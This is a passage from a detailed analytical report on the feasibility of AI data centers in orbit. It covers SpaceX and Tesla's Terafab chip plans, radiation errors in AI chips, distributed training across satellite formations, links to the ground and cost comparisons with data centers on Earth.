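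| Memory wafers per month | 700,000 | 8 million |
| EUV lithography machines | about 90 | about 720 |
| Output, with as much memory as Rubin | about 90 gigawatts a year | 1,000 gigawatts a year |

Terafab could therefore roughly double the output Musk expects from the rest of the industry, but not increase it tenfold. With chips that need less memory, the 300,000 processor wafers could supply about 150 gigawatts a year, some of which would go to Tesla's cars and robots.

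EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. The table is based on 20 EUV passes per processor wafer, five per memory wafer, and about 110,000 passes a month per machine. SemiWiki notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. ASML delivered 48 machines in 2025, according to 快科技's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026). At that rate, equipping factories to make a terawatt of chips a year would take 15 years of ASML's output.

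After the chips are printed, a packaging plant has to join the processors to their memory with very fine wiring. A shortage of this packaging has held back Nvidia's production in recent years. Manufacturers normally make processors and memory in separate factories, using different processes, and package them somewhere else. Terafab would make, package and test the chips on one site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. The companies hope this will shorten each round of chip design, which takes six to nine months, to a few weeks. But they would have to master several industries at once. For the processors, they expect to use 14A, a manufacturing process that Intel is still developing.

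### What SpaceX and Tesla have built and ordered

Terafab has two sites in Texas. Construction of the smaller one began in April 2026 at Tesla's factory in Austin, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*. The main complex is in Grimes County. Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026) reported that by late September builders there had poured concrete foundations and were clearing more land. SpaceX and Tesla have announced an initial investment of $16.8 billion and at least 3,000 jobs at the Grimes County site, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026).

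That money would pay for fewer than half of the EUV machines Terafab is considering. Terafab has told ASML it may need up to 100 by 2030, which would cost about $40 billion, but it has not placed a firm order. Musk's staff also asked Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, which make other essential equipment, for prices and delivery dates, according to TrendForce.

Reports differ on how much ASML is planning for Terafab. In July its finance chief said that its expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 took Terafab into account, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*. In December 快科技 reported that ASML had left almost all of the potential order out of its internal forecasts because it considered Musk's schedule too aggressive. The reports can both be true if ASML is preparing for a few machines rather than a hundred.

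ASML planned to deliver Terafab's first EUV machine by the end of 2026 but postponed delivery to early 2027 because the test line wasn't ready. Tom's Hardware reported in October that the machine would arrive in mid-2027 and could sit idle for some time afterward (*Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*).

Musk wants to begin volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* quotes a description of this timetable as "highly aspirational". Experienced chipmakers usually need three to five years to build an advanced factory. Counting from April 2026, that would put Terafab's first large output between 2029 and 2031, so Terafab can contribute little to Musk's launch target for the end of 2029.

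### A chip shortage gives no reason to go to orbit

Tesla faces the same chip shortage that SpaceX disclosed to investors. 张 reports that Tesla's next chip, AI5, may not reach volume production in 2027, partly because a design partner used its limited TSMC capacity for more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google. Tesla is now talking to Intel about making AI5 if Terafab is late.

A shortage like this limits data centers on the ground as much as satellites, since both need the same chips. It also weakens the case for orbit, which helps only if chips become more plentiful than places on the ground to power them, as Musk predicted in February they would. While chips are scarce, their owners do best to install them where they can start running soonest and are easiest to repair, which is on Earth.

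SpaceX itself has to choose between using chips on the ground and launching them. It plans to add about 13 gigawatts of data centers on the ground in 2027, which could take a quarter or more of the world's new AI chips that year, and any rack it launches can't be installed in Memphis. Terafab would remove this tradeoff only if it produced more chips than the grid could power.

### How radiation damages a chip

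A chip in orbit is exposed to protons trapped in Earth's magnetic field and to cosmic rays from deep space. Over time, these particles leave electric charge in the chip's insulating layers, which makes its transistors leak or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure the accumulated exposure as the *total ionizing dose*, in rads. A single particle can also cause a *single-event effect*, in which it leaves a dense trail of charge that flips a stored bit or crashes the chip. This usually does no lasting harm to the hardware, but the chip may produce a wrong answer.

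Traditional spacecraft use radiation-hardened chips, and Starlink satellites use some for control. Van Berkel rules them out for AI because they cost too much and lag several generations behind commercial chips. An orbital data center therefore has to use commercial chips and make them work despite the radiation.

Google published the first radiation test of a large AI chip as part of Suncatcher, its own plan for computing in orbit. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimated that a chip orbiting at about 650 kilometers, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, would receive 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. They then put Google's Trillium TPU and its server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis.

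The beam was wide enough to cover the whole chip package, including the memory. It struck the chip from below so that the main heat sink could stay in place and the chip could run at full power. Depending on the setting, the beam delivered from about five days' to nearly seven years' worth of orbital radiation every minute. During the test the chip ran memory checks, heavy arithmetic and a complete AI model.

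The accumulated radiation dose was a minor problem in Google's tests. The memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rads, nearly three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested, although only one chip received that much.

Single particles caused more trouble. Dividing the dose per error by 150 rads a year gives the error rate in orbit, here also scaled up to a satellite with 72 chips:

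| Error | Average dose per error | One chip | 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rads | every 6 weeks | every 14 hours |
| Memory error the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rads | every 3.5 months | every 36 hours |
| Crash of the chip | 5,000 rads | every 33 years | every 5.6 months |

The server's central processor and its memory each caused a crash about once every 400 to 450 rads. If AI1's 36 Vera processors were equally sensitive, one would crash about every two weeks.

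A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 32 on a Trillium TPU, so its memory errors could be several times as frequent. Radiation also gets stronger with altitude, and Musk's altitude range for AI1 extends to 800 kilometers. Shielding helps, but ten millimeters of aluminum around a box with six square meters of surface would weigh about 160 kilograms, close to a quarter of AI1's weight budget for everything except panels and radiators. SpaceX could save some of that weight by using the satellite's structure and cold plates as shielding.

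There is still little experience of running data center hardware in orbit. Starcloud flew the first Nvidia H100, a data center GPU from 2022, and used it to train a small language model, nanoGPT, according to *Space-CIM* (2026). The flight showed that such a chip can survive launch and do useful work. It provides little evidence about error rates, because Google's results imply that one chip would have only about nine silent errors and three or four memory errors in a year. In an earlier experiment, Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran ordinary servers on the International Space Station from 2017 to 2019, and nine of their 20 solid-state drives failed.

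### Catching errors, and what they do to a training run

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends catching errors at several levels. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each piece of data, so it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. The computer also regularly reads through its memory and repairs single flipped bits before a second bit flips in the same piece of data, a process called scrubbing. It could scrub more often when the satellite passes through regions of strong radiation.

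Neither method catches the silent errors in Google's test, which mostly began in the chip's processing circuits. The surest defense is to do each calculation on two chips and compare the answers, but that halves the useful work. Matrix multiplications, which make up most of an AI model's computation, can be checked with only a little extra work. If C = A × B, the column sums of C must equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. Rounding hides small errors from this check, but those are the least likely to matter.

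For inference, the silent errors hardly matter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google estimate about one failure per three million requests, assuming each request takes a second, and each failure affects only one answer. In training, the machines average their updates after every step, so one machine's mistake can spread to every copy of the model. A flipped bit in the last digits of a number has no more effect than ordinary rounding, but one in the exponent can turn 0.5 into 170 trillion trillion trillion. Training software can detect a value that large and discard the step, but moderate errors are harder to notice, and the Google team left their effect on training for further study.

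Uncorrectable memory errors stop the program instead. On the ground, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or one every three hours, according to its 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. The same number of chips would fit on 228 AI1 satellites. At the rate in Google's test, their memory alone would cause an interruption every nine minutes.

Training programs recover by going back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, while infrequent ones mean that each failure destroys more work. With the best spacing between them, the loss is approximately

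share of time lost = √(2 × time to save a checkpoint ÷ time between failures)

If saving takes ten seconds, Meta's run on the ground would lose about 4 percent of its time and the run in orbit about 19 percent, not counting restart time. Software that could replace the contents of one chip's damaged memory without stopping the other chips would avoid most of this loss. Radiation therefore makes long training runs in orbit slower and more complicated but doesn't rule them out.

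### How much of a rack still works after five years

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that technicians on Earth replace failed TPUs, but consider this "obviously impracticable in space". A satellite's computing capacity therefore falls as its chips fail, and Meta's figures give an idea of how fast. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of Meta's interruptions, and faulty GPU memory caused another 72. Together, these faults would affect about 9 percent of the GPUs per year, or 6 percent without the memory faults. Some of those GPUs probably worked again after a reset, so the rate of permanent failure could be even lower.

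The following estimate assumes that chips fail independently at a constant rate, that the satellite itself keeps working, and that losing one chip does not disable its neighbors:

| Chips that fail each year | Still working after five years | Average over the five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 62 of 72 | 67 |
| 6% | 53 of 72 | 62 |
| 9% | 45 of 72 | 57 |

AI1 would lose between a seventh and three-eighths of its chips by the end of its life. If 2 percent of satellites failed completely each year, the constellation would lose another tenth of its capacity over the same period.

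The most important assumption is that a failed chip leaves its neighbors working. In Nvidia's ground system, four GPUs share a removable tray. If every failed chip put its whole tray out of action, a failure rate of 6 percent would leave only about 21 chips working after five years instead of 53. SpaceX will need to redesign the power, cooling and networking so that the computer can isolate a failed chip.

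Meta's cluster was also fairly new, and electronics often fail early. SpaceX could run each computer for several weeks before launch and replace the weakest parts. Sealed computers may also last longer. In 2018, Microsoft sank a container of 855 servers off Scotland for two years. Six failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land, perhaps because the container held dry nitrogen and nobody could bump the hardware. Those servers used ordinary processors and had not been through a rocket launch, so AI1 may not do as well.

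### Obsolete chips and the case for spares

Chips become outdated even if they never fail. The best AI chips have become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. If this continues, a new chip in five years will do about 5.4 times as much work per watt. By then, an old AI1 with 53 of its chips still working would do about a seventh of the computing that new chips could do with the power it had at launch.

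But old chips are still worth running in orbit. A company on the ground retires a chip when the electricity and space it uses are worth more than its output. A satellite's sunlight costs nothing, and nobody can replace its chips with better ones. SpaceX can therefore keep using each chip until it fails or the satellite has to come down, as long as customers will pay something for the results.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extra hardware the simplest answer to failures. With 6 percent of chips failing each year, AI1 would need 98 chips at launch to have 72 working after five years. If its solar panels weakened as fast as Forethought expects, they could power only about 59 chips by then, so launching about 80 would be enough.

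Spare chips sit idle until another chip fails, which is a drawback while supply is short. SpaceX could instead launch about 16 percent more satellites, which would keep the constellation's average capacity at its planned level and put every chip to work immediately. This requires extra panels and radiators, but it protects against the loss of a whole satellite. A few spares may still be worthwhile, because operators often divide a large model among 64 chips. AI1's other eight chips could then replace failed ones for nearly two years at a 6 percent annual failure rate.

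## Training a frontier model across many satellites

One AI1 satellite could run most of today's models by itself, but training a frontier model takes thousands of racks working as a single machine, and in orbit each rack would be on a separate satellite.

### One training step on thousands of racks

In data parallelism, the simplest way to spread training over many racks, each rack holds a complete copy of the model. A training step then goes like this:

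1. Each rack takes its own share of a batch of text. A batch may contain millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The rack runs the text through its copy of the model and measures how badly the model predicted each next token.
3. It works backward through the model's layers to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Engineers call these proposed changes gradients.
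4. The racks average their gradients in a joint operation, all-reduce.
5. Every rack applies the same averaged change, so all the copies stay identical.

No rack can start the next step until all-reduce has finished, so the slowest machine or link delays all the others. According to *Agora* (2026), this method assumes a fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware that fails only occasionally. Satellites could carry identical chips, but they would have a slower network and more failures.

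The Decoder argued in June that large-scale training in orbit is out of reach for now because satellites cannot reproduce the tight coupling between the GPUs in a GB300 system. But AI1 would carry a whole rack, so its 72 GPUs would keep their internal links, which move about 130 terabytes per second in a GB300. SpaceX would lose the network between racks. A GB200 rack, the model before the GB300, has 28.8 terabits per second of network ports, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* AI1 would have about one terabit per second of laser capacity, or about a twenty-ninth as much.

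### Van Berkel's network model

In July 2026 van Berkel compared a one-gigawatt data center on the ground, with 8,000 racks, to 8,000 satellites that carry one rack each. In his comparison, the satellites fly a few hundred meters apart, either in a flat grid of 89 by 90 or in a cube of 20 by 20 by 20. Each satellite has laser links to its nearest neighbors, four in the flat grid or six in the cube, and extra links join opposite edges of the grid. The racks on the ground connect through layers of switches, which let any rack send data to any other.

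He judged each network by its bisection bandwidth, the data rate it can carry between two halves of its machines. On the ground, 4,000 racks with 72 links each, at 100 gigabytes per second per link, can send 28,800 terabytes per second to the other 4,000. In the flat grid, only 90 links cross the middle, and another 90 connect the two halves through opposite edges. Each link carries 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second, for a total of 2.25 terabytes per second. The cube has 800 such links between its halves, for a total of 10 terabytes per second.

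The next step is to find how much computing the machines do for each byte that crosses the middle:

operations per byte = 6 × tokens in the batch ÷ 12

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and all-reduce moves about 12 bytes per parameter. The number of parameters cancels out. With van Berkel's batch of one million tokens, the result is 500,000 operations per byte. Multiplying this by the bisection bandwidth gives the fastest training the network allows, here in exaFLOP/s, or billions of billions of operations per second:

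| | Racks on the ground | Flat grid in orbit | Cube in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection bandwidth, terabytes per second | 28,800 | 2.25 | 10 |
| Delay across the network, microseconds | 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Speed the network allows, exaFLOP/s | 14,400 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Speed the chips allow, exaFLOP/s | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last row assumes that each rack can do half an exaFLOP/s and spends half its capacity on useful work, which is typical of well-run training on the ground. In orbit, the network limits training speed instead of the chips, so training runs 400 to 1,800 times more slowly than on the ground.

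Van Berkel called the model crude and estimated that training costs would increase roughly a hundredfold or more. He concluded that cost-effective frontier training in orbit was not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looked optimistic. He considered inference promising because one satellite can handle a stream of requests on its own. Forethought also expects the limited bandwidth between satellites to restrict orbital data centers to inference, at least early on.

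### Faster links and larger batches

Van Berkel's figure of 100 gigabits per second is the speed of Starlink's existing lasers. If every link on AI1 carried a terabit per second, ten times as much, the flat grid would reach 11 exaFLOP/s and the cube 50. But in The Singju Post's transcript, Musk said "on the order of a terabit" of connectivity "from the satellite", which sounds like the total for all its links. Divided among four links, a terabit would give each 250 gigabits per second, and the flat grid would reach only 2.8 exaFLOP/s. Van Berkel also considered links of 10 terabits per second, with which the flat grid would reach 110 exaFLOP/s and the cube 500, still 4 to 18 times slower than on the ground.

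The flat grid is the better guide, because a cube could not hold its shape. A satellite that starts on one side of the formation's orbital plane crosses to the other side and back once per orbit. Keeping the cube's 20 layers apart would take constant thrust, and the layers would also shade one another.

Batch size matters as much as link speed. With a batch of one million tokens, each of the 8,000 racks would process only 125 tokens, and the ground cluster would finish a step on a trillion-parameter model in three milliseconds. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was already trained with much larger batches of up to 63 million tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that a 10-gigawatt training run could use 1.1 billion. Larger batches require fewer exchanges for the same amount of training, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens add little to what the model learns.

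Most frontier models, however, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, about one-eighteenth in DeepSeek-V3 and in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example. The racks still have to average the gradients for all the parameters, so each byte of traffic supports about an eighteenth as much computing as it would in a model that used every parameter for each token.

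Putting both corrections into van Berkel's formula gives these speeds for the flat grid, in exaFLOP/s:

| Speed of each link | Van Berkel's case: 1 million tokens, all parameters used | 63 million tokens, one-eighteenth used | 1.1 billion tokens, one-eighteenth used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 1.1 | 3.9 | 69 |
| 1 terabit per second | 11 | 39 | 690 |
| 10 terabits per second | 110 | 390 | 2,000 (limited by the chips) |

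With 1-terabit links, the satellites would train about 3 to 50 times more slowly than the ground cluster, depending on the batch size. That is still too slow to compete, but van Berkel's much larger gap comes partly from using a batch too small for the machine. With 10-terabit links and the largest batch, the satellites would train as fast as the ground cluster.

The largest batch, however, is for a model with 72 trillion parameters, too many for one satellite to hold. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and AI1 would have around 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, enough for about 1.3 trillion parameters. Each copy of the model would therefore need at least 56 satellites, each of which could hold a few of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that this method suits large models,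 because widening a model's layers increases computation faster than it increases the data sent between machines.

### Google's formation of 81 satellites

A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power that reaches another satellite falls with the square of the distance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that a 5-watt laser and 10-centimeter telescopes deliver at most 1.6 microwatts across 5,000 kilometers. Google wants to use standard data center optics, which can send 24 colors of light through one telescope at 400 gigabits per second each, or 9.6 terabits per second in all. These optics need about 240 microwatts, so the satellites must be at least 12 times closer together. Google puts the practical limit at about 300 kilometers.

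Within about five kilometers, Google could add more beams. The same telescope area could hold four beams at 1.25 kilometers and 16 at 320 meters, each carrying its own set of colors. So far, Google has sent 800 gigabits per second in one direction over a short path on a laboratory bench.

Google's illustrative formation for Suncatcher has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, all in one orbital plane. Each follows a slightly different orbit with the same period, so it loops around the center while the formation changes shape twice per orbit. Neighbors stay roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. Earth's equatorial bulge would slowly pull the formation out of shape. The team slightly adjusted the proportions of the loops to reduce this drift to less than 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center, which takes little propellant to correct.

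In a dawn-dusk orbit, sunlight strikes this plane nearly at right angles, so the satellites can avoid shading one another. Their size is a harder problem because two AI1 satellites, each 70 meters across, could have only 30 meters between their tips if their centers were 100 meters apart.

A formation of this size would be a much better training cluster than van Berkel's huge grid. Even without links between opposite edges, a 9-by-9 grid has nine links across the middle. At 10 terabits per second each, they carry 11 terabytes per second in total. With a 63-million-token batch and a mixture-of-experts model, that bandwidth supports about 20 exaFLOP/s of training, as much as 81 racks can usefully do. Enlarging the grid adds chips faster than it adds links across the middle, so each chip's share of that bandwidth shrinks.

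In 100 days, one formation could do about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a third of what Epoch AI estimates it took to train Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. That was the largest known training run when Epoch AI compared them. Frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace one formation could do only a few percent of a frontier run in 100 days by the end of 2026. The number of satellites grows with the square of the formation's radius, so a one-gigawatt formation would need a radius of about 10 kilometers.

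Musk did not mention tight formations in the June video. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) considers satellites spaced evenly around one orbit, where 441 of them would be 100 kilometers apart. Each could in principle send 10 terabits per second to the satellites ahead of it and behind it. But a ring has only two links between its halves, however many satellites it contains. With the same model and batch as above, those two links would limit 441 racks to about 4 exaFLOP/s, 4 percent of what their chips could do. Links to satellites on other orbits would help, though the distances between the satellites keep changing. If SpaceX wants to average gradients after every step, it will have to fly its satellites in tight formation and give them faster lasers.

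### Synchronizing less often

Van Berkel saw "no obvious alternatives to all-reduce", but machines do not have to run it after every step. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group of machines trains on its own data for many steps before exchanging anything. The groups then compute

shared change = average over all groups of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)

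A second optimizer treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, and every group then continues training from the updated model. Exchanging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic a hundredfold, which multiplies the operations per byte in van Berkel's formula by 100. According to Epoch AI, the first DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.

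Later versions send the model in pieces while training continues, which avoids a burst of traffic at each exchange. They also round the numbers they send to as few as four bits each. With these methods, AI1's lasers could carry the traffic for even a very large model. Suppose 99 formations of 81 satellites, about a gigawatt in all, trained Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, with one copy in each formation. A step would take about 13 seconds. If the formations exchanged four-bit updates every 100 steps, each would send 290 terabits every 22 minutes, an average of about 220 gigabits per second. Averaging the updates might double that rate, but it would fit within a terabit per second.

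The links between formations therefore do not rule out frontier training. It is less clear whether the resulting model would be as good as a conventionally trained one. The strongest evidence comes from Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, splitting the training of each across eight separate groups of chips. At each size, the model did about as well on tests of text and images as a conventionally trained model. The method also worked for small mixture-of-experts models.

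The two 5-billion-parameter models still mostly performed equally after further training to make them more useful. The one trained in groups scored lower on general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) and higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Differences this large in both directions suggest that the tests were noisy at this scale, so they could have missed a modest loss from training in groups.

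*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In simulations with eight data centers, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84, which is less than satellite links already provide.

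The number of groups is a bigger worry than the bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates from earlier DiLoCo results that going from one group to eight lowers quality as much as cutting computing by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 99 formations would need about 2.4 times as much computing as a conventional cluster, and 8,000 satellites training separately would need nearly six times as much. The newer results at eight groups are better than this rule predicts, and Douillard and colleagues found that the method compares more favorably as models grow. But they never used more than 16 groups, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 80 times larger than the largest Google tested.

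Teams outside the big companies have trained models with up to 40 billion parameters over the internet, and at the end of 2025 one project was working on a 72-billion-parameter model. The largest completed runs used about one-thousandth as much computing as frontier models. Epoch AI attributes this gap mainly to a lack of chips, which would not limit a company with its own constellation.

Researchers are also developing training methods that need no central point to collect updates, which would suit satellites that can reach only their neighbors. In *SPICE* (2026), each machine sends about 3 percent of its parameters at a time to a changing set of other machines. It matched the quality of a similar method while sending an eighth as much data, but the largest model had 551 million parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lets the machines' copies of the model match only approximately, so a slow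 machine delays the others less. It was tested on models of up to about a billion parameters. All these experiments took place on the ground. Starcloud's training run in orbit used a single chip, so it involved no exchange between satellites.

Training in separate groups would also help satellites because a failure stops only one group. Douillard and colleagues simulated 600,000 chips, about as many as a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would carry, with each chip failing once a year. A conventional system that could drop failed machines and carry on did useful work 69 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a system with eight groups. Radiation would interrupt chips in orbit more often than once a year, which makes the advantage larger. The Google team expects this style of training to become necessary where bandwidth and reliability are both poor, and cites Suncatcher as an example.

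Any method that lets satellites train a model together over slow links would also work for small data centers on Earth, which can use fiber that carries far more data than lasers between satellites. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites beside existing gas plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network would connect the sites at 6,000 terabits per second. They could then average gradients after every step, as in ordinary training, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI estimated the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

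Companies have already started splitting training runs between locations. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. A developer who cannot get ten gigawatts at one site can therefore look for half a gigawatt at each of 20 sites. This weakens the argument that frontier training will have to leave Earth for lack of power, at least until small sites become scarce too.

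### Reinforcement learning

The methods above concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which a satellite can do alone, sending back only the text and the scores.

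Companies seldom publish how they divide their computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which the two used about the same amount. Epoch AI also expects a future 10-gigawatt cluster to spend much of its time on reinforcement learning and generating training data. When the start-up Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. If half of a frontier model's training is reinforcement learning and four-fifths of that is generating attempts, about 40 percent of the total could run on satellites that never exchange gradients.

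The satellites would need updated copies of the model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is eight terabits of data, which would take eight seconds to send over a one-terabit link or 80 seconds over one of Starlink's present lasers. Satellites could pass it along to one another as they receive it. Some delay is acceptable because developers often train on attempts from a version two to five updates old. SpaceX could therefore keep the machines that update the model on the ground and use satellites to generate attempts. This is the most plausible way for AI1 to contribute to training a frontier model, and it needs no formations, 10-terabit lasers or untested training methods.

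### Running one model on several satellites

Running a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes only about a terabyte, a twentieth of AI1's fast memory. The rest can hold the conversations of many users at once. Even so, operators on the ground often split inference among machines because its stages use the hardware differently. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache. In decode, it uses the cache to write the answer one token at a time. Prefill needs fast arithmetic, while the speed of decode depends mostly on how quickly the hardware can read memory.

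Troch and colleagues calculated the delay from running these stages on different satellites. For prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the first satellite must send a cache of 3 to 13 gigabytes. At 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes up 24 to 31 percent of the user's wait for the first token. At 800 gigabits per second, it takes up 4 to 6 percent, about the same as in a ground system. Moving the satellites from 300 meters to 1,000 kilometers apart adds only three milliseconds, so satellites spread around an orbit could work this way.

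Some operators go further and split a mixture-of-experts model, running its experts on different machines from its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Each new token then needs a round trip between machines at every layer. For a model with 94 layers on satellites 100 kilometers apart, the trips add 63 milliseconds per token and limit each user to about 16 tokens per second. The satellites would have to be within one to three kilometers of each other to serve users at 100 tokens per second with no more than a tenth of the time spent on these trips. SpaceX can avoid the problem by keeping each model on one satellite, but it would give up some of the efficiency that large ground clusters get from sharing experts among many requests.

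### Delay and data rates to the ground

Musk's figure of three milliseconds covers only one direction. Troch and colleagues modeled the round trip for a user who connects through a network like Starlink. It takes about 5 milliseconds for a user directly below the satellites' orbital plane. The dawn-dusk orbit passes over places where it is early morning or evening, so users near the equator at noon or midnight are a quarter of the way around the world from it. Their round trip takes about 80 milliseconds, not counting delays from routing or queues.

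The delay hardly matters in a chat, but an AI agent that uses tools on Earth, such as one that edits and tests code in a company's own systems, might have to wait for a round trip each time it calls a tool. A thousand consecutive calls at 80 milliseconds each would add 80 seconds, which is tolerable in a task that takes hours but not when controlling a robot. SpaceX could reduce the wait by running common tools on the satellite's own processors.

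The data rate to the ground has drawn more criticism. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the petabits per second that move inside ground data centers with the gigabits per second that links to orbit can carry, and calls the gap a critical bottleneck. (A petabit is a million gigabits.) The gap would prevent a company from splitting one tightly coupled job between Earth and orbit. But most of a data center's internal traffic never reaches its users, so a job run entirely in orbit would not need to send that traffic to the ground.

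Sending text takes little communications capacity. Even if one AI1 produced a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, it would send only 32 megabits per second. A gigawatt of such satellites would send about 270 gigabits per second. If prompts were ten times as long as answers, users would send up 2.7 terabits per second. BCG, a consultancy, puts current radio links at 1 to 10 gigabits per second, but SpaceX can use many satellites at once. It designed each Starlink V3 to receive 160 gigabits per second from the ground and send down 1 terabit per second, so the prompts would take up the uplink capacity of about 17 of them.

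Turyshev treats the amount of data exchanged with the ground per unit of computing energy as one of the main limits on serving users on Earth. Text inference needs little data for the energy it uses, while live video needs much more. He considers orbital computing more credible at first for data that originates in space, such as satellite images, and for processing inside communications networks. These uses avoid most of the traffic to the ground, but they would not provide enough work for a million AI satellites.

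Uploading the training data is also manageable if it is text. Meta trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model on more than 30 trillion tokens, or about 120 terabytes. A radio link of 10 gigabits per second could upload that in 27 hours. NASA has demonstrated an optical link of 200 gigabits per second from orbit to the ground, and at that speed the upload would take 80 minutes. Video collections are far larger, and uploading 100 petabytes at the same speed would take 46 days. SpaceX would therefore need several ground stations working at once, with others in reserve because clouds block the light.

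## What compute in orbit would cost

In a February 2026 interview published by Patel, Musk predicted that space would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI" within 36 months, and perhaps within 30. He based this on the cost of solar power. He said Chinese solar cells cost 25 to 30 cents per watt, each produces about five times as much power in orbit as on the ground, and a satellite in constant sunlight needs no batteries. He concluded that power would be ten times cheaper in space. He also expected cells for space to cost less to make, because they need little glass and no heavy frame. His one condition was that reaching orbit becomes cheap.

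Musk also predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing each year than the total running on Earth, as Ma (2026) reported in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*.

Musk does not seem to have moved these dates, but he has said less about cost since. In June he set targets for launch rates. On the August earnings call he concentrated on data centers on the ground, which he called a "trivial problem" for rocket engineers. Sataua (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* that he gave a tentative target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling on the ground by the end of 2027. SpaceX had been more cautious in its registration statement, which van Berkel quotes, telling investors that the timeline for launching 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

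Musk's reasoning about solar cells is sound, but they are a very small part of a data center's cost. Running a gigawatt of chips on solar power takes about 4.6 gigawatts of panels on the ground and 1.25 gigawatts on AI1 satellites. At 30 cents per watt, the cells cost $1.4 billion on the ground and $0.4 billion in orbit. Using orbit therefore saves $1 billion on cells, in a project that costs more than $40 billion.

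### A gigawatt on the ground

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Chips and other computing hardware account for $30 billion. The other $14 billion pays for the building, land, electrical and cooling equipment, and construction labor.

In a separate model of a grid-connected American data center, Epoch AI puts the total cost at $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly share of the construction and hardware costs. The model's electricity bill comes from five numbers:

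1 million kilowatts × 71% average use × 1.14 for cooling and other overhead × 8,760 hours × 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour = $590 million a year

Electricity is therefore about 7 percent of the annual cost, less than the 10 to 15 percent that Patel suggested to Musk. Five years of free power would save about $3 billion. Nishball and colleagues say that grid power in major American markets can already cost around 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price the saving would be $5.3 billion, which is still small compared with the price of the chips. The chips' lifespan affects the cost more. Epoch AI's annual total rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

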